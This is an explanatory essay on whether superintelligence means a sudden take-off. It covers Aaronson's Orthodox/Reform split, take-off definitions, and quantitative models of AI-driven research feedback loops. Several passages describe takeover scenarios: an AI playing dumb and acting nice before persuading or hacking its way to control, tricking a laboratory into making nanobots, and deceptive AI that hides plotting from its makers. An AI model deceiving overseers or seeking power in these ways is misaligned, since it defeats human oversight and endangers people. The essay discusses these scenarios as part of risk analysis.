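# Orthodox and Reform AI Safety: Does Superintelligence Mean a Sudden Take-off?

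## Who are the Orthodox and Reform camps, and what do they disagree about?

"Orthodox" and "Reform" are informal names for two camps among people who worry that advanced artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson borrowed the names from two branches of Judaism in *Reform AI Alignment*, a November 2022 blog post about AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. In Aaronson's account, the Orthodox camp came first and is exemplified by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Aaronson placed himself in the later Reform camp, which he guessed already included a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies.

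Both camps expect AI to transform the world and accept that the result could be a disaster, but they disagree about how that would happen. The Orthodox camp thinks a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task, would become overwhelmingly powerful very soon after it appeared. The Reform camp thinks that trouble is more likely to build up slowly and visibly, and that intelligence alone would give an AI only limited power in a world that also depends on factories, power stations and people.

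Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had known Yudkowsky's circle since the mid-2000s but kept his distance from its main cause, AI safety. In an April 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said he had stayed away because a science needs a clear mathematical theory or data to show researchers when they are wrong, and for decades alignment had neither. He changed his mind after OpenAI built the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, because people could now test safety ideas on working systems. He agreed to spend a year at OpenAI and wrote the post nearly halfway through it, days before the company released ChatGPT.

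### The eight contrasts

Aaronson listed eight differences between the camps, six of them about priorities and conduct. In his account, the Orthodox think that a few elite engineers will decide humanity's fate within a decade or two, and they put little hope in public outreach. They fear an AI agent that has strange goals and deceives its makers, so they have limited interest in safety research on the much weaker systems available at the time. They discuss "pivotal acts", drastic steps such as using a well-behaved AI to impose worldwide surveillance so that nobody can build a dangerous one, and they find mainstream science too slow to help. Reformers think that AI risk depends on everything else happening in the world, such as a war over Taiwan that could change who gets the best chips, and that the public must have a say. They worry at least as much about bad people using powerful AI, and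 they learn what they can from existing systems. They also suspect that a pivotal act would itself cause a catastrophe, and they want the support of mainstream scientists.

The remaining two contrasts, numbers 5 and 8 on the list, are the ones that bear on superintelligence.

The fifth disagreement is about speed. Aaronson wrote that the Orthodox worry most about "FOOM", slang for a very fast rise in AI capability, in which an AI might go "from innocuous-looking to plotting to kill all humans" within hours or days. Reformers worry most about a "slow-moving trainwreck". He compared this to climate change, where well-informed people can see what is coming decades ahead and still fail to align everyone's incentives to stop it.

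The eighth disagreement is about what an AI would need to become dangerous. Aaronson called the Orthodox "maximalists about the power of pure, unaided superintelligence". In their stories, an AI with only an internet connection works out how to commandeer whatever else it needs. For example, it messages a laboratory and tricks the staff into making nanobots, microscopic machines that then follow its orders. A Reformer expects even a hostile AI to need a stable power source, robust interfaces to the physical world and probably human allies before it poses much of a threat to humanity's existence.

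Number 5 is ambiguous. An AI that turns from innocuous to murderous has changed what it is trying to do, or what it lets people see, and that could happen overnight in a system whose abilities had grown steadily for years. Aaronson dealt with this more carefully when he spoke to Filan. He said he would agree with Yudkowsky that humanity was doomed if AIs like GPT gave way in a single step to AIs that only pretended to be like GPT while they plotted. He thought it likelier that the ability to deceive would develop gradually, like every other ability so far. An AI that could fool the whole world would come after AIs that tried to deceive and did it badly, or that fooled one person and failed with the next. His example was a request to GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently from other numbers. GPT wrote one, but the program included a condition called "not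 five", which gave the trick away. Aaronson put GPT's ability to deceive at about the level of a preschooler's. So his case for a slow trainwreck rested on two expectations, that abilities rise smoothly and that the dangerous ones become visible early, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

### Objections to the list

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave the most useful reply, defending the Orthodox side in the comments under the post. He thought the first four contrasts were lopsided but basically right, and called numbers 5 to 8 mischaracterisations.

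Kokotajlo objected that even Yudkowsky had often mentioned take-off times as long as six months. Kokotajlo's own estimate was a few months to a few years, though he had lately moved towards the faster end. He agreed that an AI needs electricity and some way to act on the physical world. The Orthodox claim is that a smart enough AI would get these fairly easily, by playing dumb, acting nice, and then persuading or hacking its way to the rest. He suspected that the main disagreement was over how hard it would be for an AI to win human allies. He also denied that the Orthodox are careless about pivotal acts, or that they would reject mainstream science if it could move quickly enough.

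Aaronson replied that these were quibbles and that the axes of disagreement still held. He remembered Yudkowsky talking of hours or days in his earlier writings. He proposed counting a rise that takes a year or less as FOOM, one that takes a decade or more as not FOOM, and anything in between as indeterminate. By that definition, he placed himself firmly in the not-FOOM camp. He also conceded nothing about the means an AI would use. He said he had been reading Yudkowsky's stories for fifteen years in which an AI emails instructions to a laboratory, the laboratory unwittingly makes the nanobots, and the story ends there. He expected that last step to contain "enormous bottlenecks", and he saw AI as severely limited by its interfaces with the physical world for at least the next century.

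Kokotajlo accepted the rule. He was pretty confident that the rise would take less than a decade and thought it could easily take less than a year. He understood Yudkowsky to hold the same view. He wrote that he would be a Reformist if he were confident it would take more than a decade. He also expected people to readily hand AIs control of the relevant machinery, without being tricked. This is much less exotic than the nanobots-by-email scenario, and Aaronson's list of practical requirements is a weak objection to it because humans would supply the power source and interfaces themselves.

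In part of their exchange, Aaronson and Kokotajlo seem to disagree about ethics but actually disagree about speed. Both thought that AI able to destroy the world with the help of bad people would arrive before AI able to do it alone. Aaronson guessed that the interval would last decades. Kokotajlo guessed about a year, and put the chance that humans would use AI to destroy the world during that year at about 5%. Someone who expects people to have dangerous tools for decades will naturally give misuse a higher priority than someone who expects only a year. Other readers also traced the disagreement to speed. A commenter called ultimaniacy argued that the rest of the Orthodox position depends on two tenets, that FOOM will happen and that a failure kills everybody. In ultimaniacy's view, a sudden rise leaves no room for trial and error, and without one, AI is just one of many new technologies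 with hard-to-predict risks. Andy McKenzie thought that all the other contrasts derive from number 5.

The labels annoyed some people. In the thread *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment* on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, one commenter called them purely harmful and good only for "further division and tribal warfare". The commenter said Aaronson had reinforced the idea of AI safety as a religion, split the field into two ideological groups, and joined one of them in the same post. The commenter also objected that he had given the other side a name that suggests rigid tradition and his own side one that suggests repair. A second participant welcomed the framing because it put long-standing divisions into words. Under the original post, Connor Flexman, who said he leaned Reform on many of the points, complained that the descriptions made the Orthodox look so overconfident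 and elitist that nobody could comfortably hold even those of their opinions that might be true.

These complaints about manners are fair, but a more serious objection is that the camps may not exist. An early commenter told Aaronson that his list doesn't match how people's opinions actually group together. For instance, plenty of people do not think humanity is doomed but are still wary of public campaigning. Another reader scored himself on all eight points and came out Reform on five, Orthodox on two and neither on one. The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised safety research on current models at Anthropic and Redwood Research, and that MIRI had its own project on training language models, which makes the supposed lack of interest in existing systems seem exaggerated. In the LessWrong thread, one participant thought the only real underlying division was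 an older one between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher who expects advanced AI to develop from familiar methods in recognisable steps.

Aaronson also changed what he meant by the words. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), he used "Orthodox" for Yudkowsky's whole scenario of doom and objected mainly to a different part of it, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He thought that great intelligence and a monstrous goal could coexist but would take some effort to combine, and he gave a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. Two months later, in slides also titled *Reform AI Alignment* for a talk in Montenegro, Aaronson (2023) set "Reform" beside the worries of AI ethics and of traditional alignment under the motto "Whatever the worry, start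 where you can make progress!" A person could follow this advice about research while expecting FOOM next year, and Aaronson argued on one slide that even if Yudkowsky's followers were right, people might as well pursue the research open to them.

The list is therefore a rough way to sort people. Contrasts 5 and 8 withstand the criticism better than the other six because each contains a claim about the world that is true or false regardless of who believes it. Assessing these claims requires specifying how fast "fast" is and what is supposed to rise.

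### What counts as a fast take-off

"Take-off" here means the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Usage elsewhere is looser. The research group AI Impacts describes it as something like AI going from "a small source of influence in the world" to "an overwhelming one", and notes that the criteria for when a take-off has happened are generally ambiguous. Influence also differs from ability, since a brilliant AI could have little influence if nobody had connected it to anything.

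The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known scale in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Kokotajlo's range of a few months to a few years is moderate on this scale, but under Aaronson's rule it falls partly in FOOM and partly in the indeterminate middle. So two people can agree on how long a take-off will last and still disagree about whether to call it sudden.

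In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano proposed a test that anyone could in principle check against economic statistics. A take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, close to the recent norm, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow take-off would be a greater economic upheaval than any in living memory.

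Christiano thought a slow take-off was more likely. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something, so somebody will build that version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military capability. The most capable systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already radically changed.

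Historical data give his view some support. AI Impacts looked for periods when world output doubled without first having doubled over a stretch four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Nobody has direct output figures for the Stone Age, so this evidence is weak, but it suggests that growth has seldom jumped without first speeding up more gradually.

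*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong discussion, uses some arithmetic to show that a "slow" take-off in this sense can still be very quick. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that human output stays near 1 while AI output triples every year. When AI output reaches 1, the total is 2. A year later AI output is 3 and the total is 4, which is the first doubling within a single year. Four years before AI output reached 1, it was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. Over those four years the economy nearly doubled through AI alone, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. The take-off therefore counts as slow, even though AI went from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. On these assumptions, it would count as fast only if AI output grew more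 than about threefold a year.

The test is also limited because it tracks the economy. Yudkowsky thinks growth might stay close to normal until a superintelligence acts, in which case the statistics wouldn't settle the question until it was too late to matter. More recent writers tend to time take-off from what AI can do. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), starts from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and calls the period after that the "superhuman gap". He treats the time workplaces take to adopt such AI separately, and thinks regulation is a strong reason adoption could take more than three years.

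### The speed claim and the power claim

Alexander's separation of what AI can do from what the world lets it do is the one that Aaronson's list needs. Call what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task its capability. Power is the ability to change the world as one wishes, and it also depends on resources, access and the cooperation of others. The Orthodox position then contains two claims:

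- The speed claim: AI will go from roughly human level to far beyond it within about a year.
- The power claim: a superintelligence could quickly gain control of the world even if it began with few resources.

The usual argument for the speed claim is that AI will take over the research that makes better AI. That argument doesn't imply that the resulting system could obtain a factory. The power claim is about what happens once a superintelligence exists, whether building it took a week or thirty years. Bostrom's own case also separates the two claims. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of his book from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes the intelligence explosion in the thesis under debate, but has a separate premise, called "Superpower", that a superintelligence has the "cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on earth under its control.

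All four combinations of the two claims are coherent.

| | Accepts the power claim | Rejects the power claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the speed claim** | The Orthodox view: AI leaps past humans within about a year, and the superintelligence soon controls the world. | AI leaps past humans within about a year, but then waits on laboratories, supply chains and human allies. |
| **Rejects the speed claim** | AI creeps up on human ability over many years, but a system that gets well past it soon outmatches states. | Aaronson's view in 2022: the rise takes a decade or more, and practical bottlenecks limit what a superintelligence can do. |

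Christopher David King defended the bottom-left view in the comments on Aaronson's post. He doubted FOOM because he expected research to approach human-level AI gradually, without any giant leap. But he thought such an AI would rapidly outclass the United States and China, reasoning that once a system can beat one human, it needs only a constant factor more to beat many. He allowed one exception, an AI that needed so much computing power that it could not expand quickly. King's reasoning is too quick, since states have armies and power stations as well as people to outthink, but it shows that someone can expect AI capabilities to grow gradually and still expect an AI to conquer states quickly.

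In Aaronson's later writing, his doubts about speed softened a good deal, but his doubts about the most extreme version of the power claim softened much less. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 comments on a draft of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, he wrote that any empirically minded person ought to be moving in Yudkowsky's direction. The timescale of *AI 2027* felt aggressive to him, but he could not rule out self-modifying AI agents loose on the internet within two years, perhaps even in charge of critical infrastructure and weapons. That is a long way from "firmly in the not-FOOM camp". But when he read the passage where the AI releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the surface of the earth in hours or days, he still felt that there must be "practical bottlenecks" the story had left out.

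Someone can reject both claims and still think AI is dangerous. Replying to Aaronson in 2022, Kosoy called the question of whether an AI could take over from minimal resources relatively minor. In a slow take-off, she argued, people would gradually put AI in charge of everything because it did the work better and more cheaply. They would patch over each accident and forget it, and by the end humanity would face an AI civilisation already running the machinery that people need to survive. This scenario is closer to Aaronson's slow-moving trainwreck than to the Orthodox stories, and it requires neither a sudden leap nor nanobots. The speed claim concerns how much warning people would get, and the power claim concerns what an AI would need in order to do harm.

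### The sceptics

Some people belong to neither camp because they doubt that superintelligence is coming or that the idea makes sense. Aaronson debated one of them, the psychologist Steven Pinker, earlier in 2022. When a reader asked how that debate fitted with his new list, he replied that he faced "the curse of the moderate". He had to stress to "Pinkerites" that one can coherently imagine superhuman intelligence across virtually all domains, that AI might well achieve it this century, and that the effects would plausibly be enormous. He then had to remind "Yudkowskyites" that such intelligence would not more or less automatically mean FOOM.

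In the same comments, the physicist Mark Srednicki argued that natural general intelligence took millions of years to evolve and depends on a body that constantly takes in information, acts on its surroundings and reshapes its own brain in response. Nobody was proposing to build anything close to that, so he considered the danger basically nonexistent and thought people would do better to worry about nuclear war and climate change. Aaronson replied that the Wright brothers needed three years to do, by different means, what had taken evolution millions. He also told Filan that he saw no reason to treat the human brain as the upper limit on intelligence, since mundane things such as its energy supply and the width of the birth canal had limited it.

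The speed claim and the power claim hardly arise for a sceptic of this kind. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide opinion into "transformationalists", who think that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who do not believe AI can or will live up to such expectations. By this division, Yudkowsky and Aaronson are both transformationalists. Fisher and Severini argue that the question of whether AI will be transformative comes logically before the question of whether the change will help or harm. They trace the split largely to assumptions that technical expertise cannot settle, about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what period predictions should cover, and what path technology follows in the long run.

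Aaronson has since moved further from the sceptics. In September 2026, after AI systems had solved a string of famous mathematical problems, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence begins to remake the world, had already started and was "just wildly unevenly distributed". He did not return to the nanobot scenario, but he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about what civilisation's greatest challenge would be, and that he himself had been wrong. Twenty years earlier, he and most of his colleagues had believed that AI would not take over the world in their lifetimes.

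## Why might AI capability rise suddenly?

The oldest argument for the speed claim comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

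Good's premises don't quite guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10% better, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, as Good requires, but none is more than about 21% better than the original. The argument also doesn't specify how long each redesign takes, which could be a week or a decade. Later writers have tried to work out how much each round would gain and how long it would take, using evidence from evolution, board games, neuroscience and the economics of research.

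### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the chimpanzee

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later collected as a book. Hanson believed change could be fast. He estimated that economic growth became roughly 250 times faster when farming replaced hunting, and roughly 60 times faster again when industry replaced farming. Another jump of that kind would cut the doubling time of the world economy from about fifteen years to between three weeks and three months.

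Hanson rejected the idea that a single AI project could leave everyone else behind. He saw intelligence as a large collection of specific skills and knowledge that people have built up through many small innovations. Inventors also copy one another and trade. To overtake the world, a small team would have to out-innovate everyone else combined.

Yudkowsky answered that past growth is a poor guide because farmers and engineers improved their tools while the human brain, which did the inventing, stayed the same. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a critical blog post, quotes an exchange in which he made the same point to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a graph on which a $1,000 computer first matched a human brain, then became a thousand times as powerful and then a billion times, all on the same steady trend. Yudkowsky asked why the trend would continue unchanged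 once computers had surpassed the people who design them.

Five years after the debate, Yudkowsky published *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report meant to make the disagreement more rigorous. He argued that the key quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI's thinking produces better algorithms or faster computers, which in turn produce more thinking. If each unit of thinking yields more than one unit in return, the process accelerates. Otherwise, it dies down. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and say which historical facts would prove it wrong.

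His main evidence included the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their lines separated only six or seven million years ago, after animals had been evolving brains for hundreds of millions of years. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. But humans have been to the moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. If such a small change in design made such a big difference in ability, AI developers might also get an enormous jump in capability from a modest-looking change.

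Yudkowsky didn't think brain size alone explained the difference. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so evolution favors larger brains only while the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. When Yudkowsky announced the report on LessWrong, he said the growth of hominid brains was evidence that additional brain tissue had become more valuable over time, presumably because the wiring had improved. In AI terms, better algorithms would make additional computing power more useful. If returns had been falling steeply, each further step towards human intelligence should have taken longer to evolve than the last, and he saw no sign of that.

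In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano replied to the chimpanzee argument. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, not for skill at science and technology, and the abilities that later made humans so powerful were of little use to them. Once those abilities became useful, above all the ability to accumulate knowledge and pass it on, evolution started to favour them and they improved quickly. AI companies, by contrast, have been trying to make their systems useful from the start, so they shouldn't suddenly find a huge, easy gain in usefulness that they had missed.

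Christiano argues that slightly worse versions will come first in Good's feedback loop too. Before any AI is excellent at improving AI, a mediocre one will already have sped up research somewhat. By the time humans drop out of the process completely, they will be contributing only a little, so progress won't suddenly speed up when they leave.

Christiano's reply seems right about chimpanzees. The comparison shows that a small change in a brain can have huge consequences when nothing was selecting for them, whereas a company that tests every new model on hundreds of tasks is selecting for them. But his reply assumes that weaker versions of a powerful AI would be useful enough for people to notice, build and improve, and that depends on the kind of AI.

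### Is human level a natural stopping place?

*The Problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to its case for general readers, argues that AI wouldn't level off once it is about as good as a person, because human brains are nowhere near any physical limit. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, computers can have far larger working memories, and engineers can update an AI's software while it is in use. They can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by plugging in ten times as many chips.

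MIRI's favourite example is the board game Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, went from random play to playing far better than any human in three days.

It is hard to dispute that AI could surpass human level, and few people in either of Aaronson's camps would. The Go example is weaker evidence about how fast that would happen. The three days covered only one training run, which followed years in which DeepMind's engineers built earlier versions and learned what worked. Chess programs took much longer to pass through the human range. One first entered human tournaments in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion thirty years later. Go also suits a self-taught machine unusually well, because a computer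 can play millions of games against itself and determine with certainty who won each one. It can't do the same for running a company or testing a drug.

Even within AlphaGo Zero's training run, improvement took a measurable amount of compute. According to a comment on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the published curve shows the program going from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between about hour 15 and hour 40. The commenter estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute, if developers tune the program properly at each size. Today's largest training runs are already expensive, so a 300-fold increase could take years to reach by buying chips alone. Software improvements would have to supply much of it.

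### A jump from a new kind of AI

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the algorithms of the brain, makes the most developed recent case for a very sudden rise, and it doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He thinks large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will never become superintelligent, but that somebody will eventually discover a different kind of AI that can. In 2025 he guessed that this would probably take 5 to 25 years. He expected superintelligence to follow within two years of the new kind of AI first doing anything impressive, and possibly in the same week.

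Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has roughly 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one general learning method repeated many times. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which is small. Yet the same design, unmodified, let people invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. So there is a fairly simple and extremely powerful learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out how to write down.

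Byrnes's estimates are far lower than those of other forecasters. He thinks researchers would need between zero and 30 person-years of work to turn a seemingly irrelevant version of the new kind of AI into a superintelligence. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research in the scenario *AI 2027*, with AI doing much of it. He expects that one gaming graphics card would provide about enough computing power to train a human-level system of the new kind, and that training would take a couple of weeks on a few better chips.

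Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would be useless for a long time and then very good because of how it would learn. A language model begins by imitating vast amounts of human writing, so it picks up useful abilities early, and people can sell it and improve it while it is still far from human level. A brain-like AI would have to work things out from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. Most of the effort would go into getting it to the point where it could use language and do intellectual work at all. He thinks anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would have stopped it before that point. This challenges Christiano's view because the weaker versions would exist, but hardly anyone would want them.

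Byrnes also explains how his route differs from the usual one by means of a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Most people who expect a fast take-off from language models think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that huge numbers of AI researchers will increase optimisation power even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once somebody has the right idea. He also disagrees with Yudkowsky, arguing that by the time an AI is brilliant at AI research, it will be brilliant at everything else and the important change will already have happened.

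The commenter who analysed Go also examined this argument. They argued that language models have a simple core too, which an expert could explain in about 30 pages, yet the field took many years to get from the basic idea to the systems of 2025. The first brain-like AI would probably be inefficient and need a thousand times more computing power than a brain, but somebody with a giant data centre would run it anyway. So more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, a much larger machine would already be doing big chunks of AI research. Developers would also combine the new method with language models and imitation of human work to get something useful sooner.

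Byrnes had anticipated part of this, writing that a smooth take-off requires some obstacle that keeps the new AI from reaching superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, but still lets it do impressive things. He couldn't see what the obstacle would be. The commenter suggests efficiency, since getting from a thousand times less efficient than the brain to about as efficient would itself take a long research programme. This is a reasonable suggestion because roughly the same thing happened with language models, though Byrnes argued in a note added in July 2026 that their efficiency gains came largely from features a brain-like AI wouldn't share.

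These claims are hard to test, because an AI that stays obscure until just before it becomes superintelligent gives outsiders very little to observe beforehand. The premise about language models can be tested sooner, and the evidence since 2025 has gone against Byrnes. He had classed them with programming tools, as aids to research that would never become researchers. By September 2026, as Aaronson noted, AI systems had solved a string of famous mathematical problems. Byrnes's own test was whether an AI could found a billion-dollar company with no human help, which is a different sort of task, so his premise could still be true. But if an idea is still missing, existing AI now looks more likely to help find it, and the new system now looks more likely to arrive in a world already used to very capable machines.

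### The feedback loop in numbers

For systems that develop out of today's AI, the claim that take-off would be sudden depends mainly on Good's loop. Good gave no timescale for the loop, and several economists and philosophers have tried to supply one. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a group of papers on it in 2025. One of them, *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes improvements in AI software, improvements in chip technology and the production of more chips. AI could speed up all three, but a chip factory takes years to build, whereas a company can copy a better algorithm to all its machines in an afternoon. A very fast take-off would therefore have to come mostly from software.

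Software quality here means how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. If quality doubles, the same chips can, for example, run twice as many copies of an equally able system.

Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research input (all the research done on the problem so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, cumulative research must quadruple for software quality to double.

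Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. To double software quality, the total stock of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each successive doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so twice as much research gets done each month. Dividing the first factor by the second gives the result:

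time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling

When r is above 1, the multiplier is less than 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI is still doing all the research and improving itself.

Take a first doubling of six months. A thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten doublings, since 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024.

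- If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The second takes a little over four months, the tenth about eight days, and all ten together about 20 months.
- If r is 1.2, each takes about 89% as long, and the ten take about 38 months.
- If r is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer, and the ten take about 12 years.

For comparison, software efficiency has recently improved about threefold a year, and at that pace a thousandfold gain takes a little over six years.

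So progress can accelerate a great deal without a sudden jump over a few days. Even in the first case, the first three doublings take more than half the time, and they make the software only eight times as good. Raising r has a limited effect, because however large it is, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before. Ten doublings that begin with a six-month one therefore take at least about a year. To get a thousandfold gain in a week with r equal to 2, the first doubling would have to take about two days.

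The starting pace therefore matters as much as r. For software to improve a thousandfold within a year, Aaronson's cut-off for FOOM, the first doubling must take about three and a half months if r is 2, or just under two months if r is 1.2. Research would have to be going about twice as fast as the recent pace when AI takes over in the first case, and about four times as fast in the second. Neither speed is absurd, so measurements of how much AI already speeds up research matter a lot for the speed claim.

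The same arithmetic reveals a weakness in the model. With r equal to 2, all the doublings after the tenth, however many there are, would fit into less than three weeks, so software quality would become infinite on a particular date. Something has to stop this, and Forethought's modelling includes a ceiling on software efficiency, but nobody knows where it is. In a comment under the LessWrong post of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors explained that he had asked various people how far AI might improve on the brain's efficiency, and had others review the answers. He called the resulting limits especially speculative and agreed that critics could fairly ask for a much wider range, which would put more weight on very dramatic explosions.

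It is also unclear how much a thousandfold gain in efficiency would raise intelligence. The commenter on Byrnes's essay expected that, around the level of top human experts, ten times as much compute would improve an AI by about 1.2 standard deviations on the human scale. If better software has the same effect as more compute, a thousandfold gain would improve it by about 3.6 standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average member of a profession and the best of six thousand. An AI that already matched the top experts and then gained this much would be remarkable, but it may fall short of the godlike intellect in the Orthodox stories. It would also think very quickly and exist in many copies, which might matter more.

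### How large is r?

Forethought's central estimate of r was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers everything from a loop that dies out immediately to one that accelerates extremely fast. Taking other uncertainties into account as well, Forethought estimated a roughly 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of ordinary progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

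In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill explained why the estimates are so imprecise. One method compares growth in the number of published papers, used as a measure of research effort, with growth in software efficiency. They applied it to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The central estimate was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was large enough that the estimates as a whole fell on both sides of 1.

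The second method uses data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models in general improved about threefold. Weighting compute at two-thirds of the research effort and staff at one-third, and comparing growth rates on a logarithmic scale, gives an r of about 0.96. This is so close to 1 that a small error in any input could put r above 1.

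The inputs to these estimates contain errors. OpenAI's researchers borrow ideas from universities and other companies, and language-model researchers borrow from image researchers, so neither measure counts all the effort behind the progress. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in AI companies, and if so, counting it would raise r. The estimates also assume that software has improved at a constant rate, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress.

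In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders have offered too little evidence for it. He points out that good ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures. His main example is that keeping the density of computer chips doubling at a steady rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He adds that a process with many steps moves at the pace of its slowest one, that physical limits eventually slow growth, and that performance on many tasks rises by only the same amount each time computing power doubles.

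The chip example supports Thorstad less than it appears to. An 18-fold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings. Over the same four decades, chip density doubled about twenty times, or about five times for each doubling of research effort, so r for chip density was about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but a loop with an r of 5 would still accelerate sharply if the chips could do their own research and needed no factories. A loop accelerates if its researchers multiply faster than ideas get harder to find. Measurements of r already include the growing difficulty, and for AI software they are near the dividing line.

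His point about the slowest step is much harder to answer, and Ho and Whitfill's numbers give it a good deal of force.

### A shortage of compute for experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. They train a model to test an idea, and often find that it doesn't work, or that it works in a small model but not in a large one. A million AIs doing this research with the chips of a thousand human researchers would have plenty of ideas but would wait a long time to test them. As Ho and Whitfill put it, even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, the researcher behind the early GPT models, couldn't produce infinite progress in five minutes.

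The worked example ignored this by assuming that doubling AI labour doubles research. Ho and Whitfill considered a standard economic formula, Cobb-Douglas, in which research depends on both labour and compute, and either can partly replace the other. They gave compute a weight of about two-thirds because that is roughly its share of AI companies' research spending. With compute fixed, doubling labour then multiplies research by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26%. The loop accelerates only if r/3 is greater than 1, so r has to exceed 3. None of their estimates reached that level.

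Applied to the same six-month first doubling, the penalty is severe. The multiplier from one doubling to the next becomes 2^(1/r − 1/3).

| r | Thousandfold gain if labour is all that counts | Thousandfold gain if compute has a two-thirds weight and stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 15 months | about 4 years |
| 2 | 20 months | about 9 years |
| 1.2 | 38 months | about 37 years |
| 0.8 | 12 years | over 300 years |

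The right-hand column shows how much the case for a sudden rise depends on thinking being able to replace experiments. It isn't a forecast, since companies will keep buying chips. The recent rapid growth in compute is a large part of why software has kept improving so quickly. Under a stricter formula, in which research can't keep growing without more compute, the supply of chips would limit progress and no value of r would produce an explosion.

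Better software could ease the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Very good researchers could also ease it by predicting which experiments will fail and not running them. The two-thirds figure comes from companies that buy chips for human researchers, and it assumes that these companies spend their money efficiently. It is weak evidence about a laboratory with thousands of times more researchers per chip. The shortage there might be worse than the formula implies, or the researchers might find ways round it that nobody has had reason to look for.

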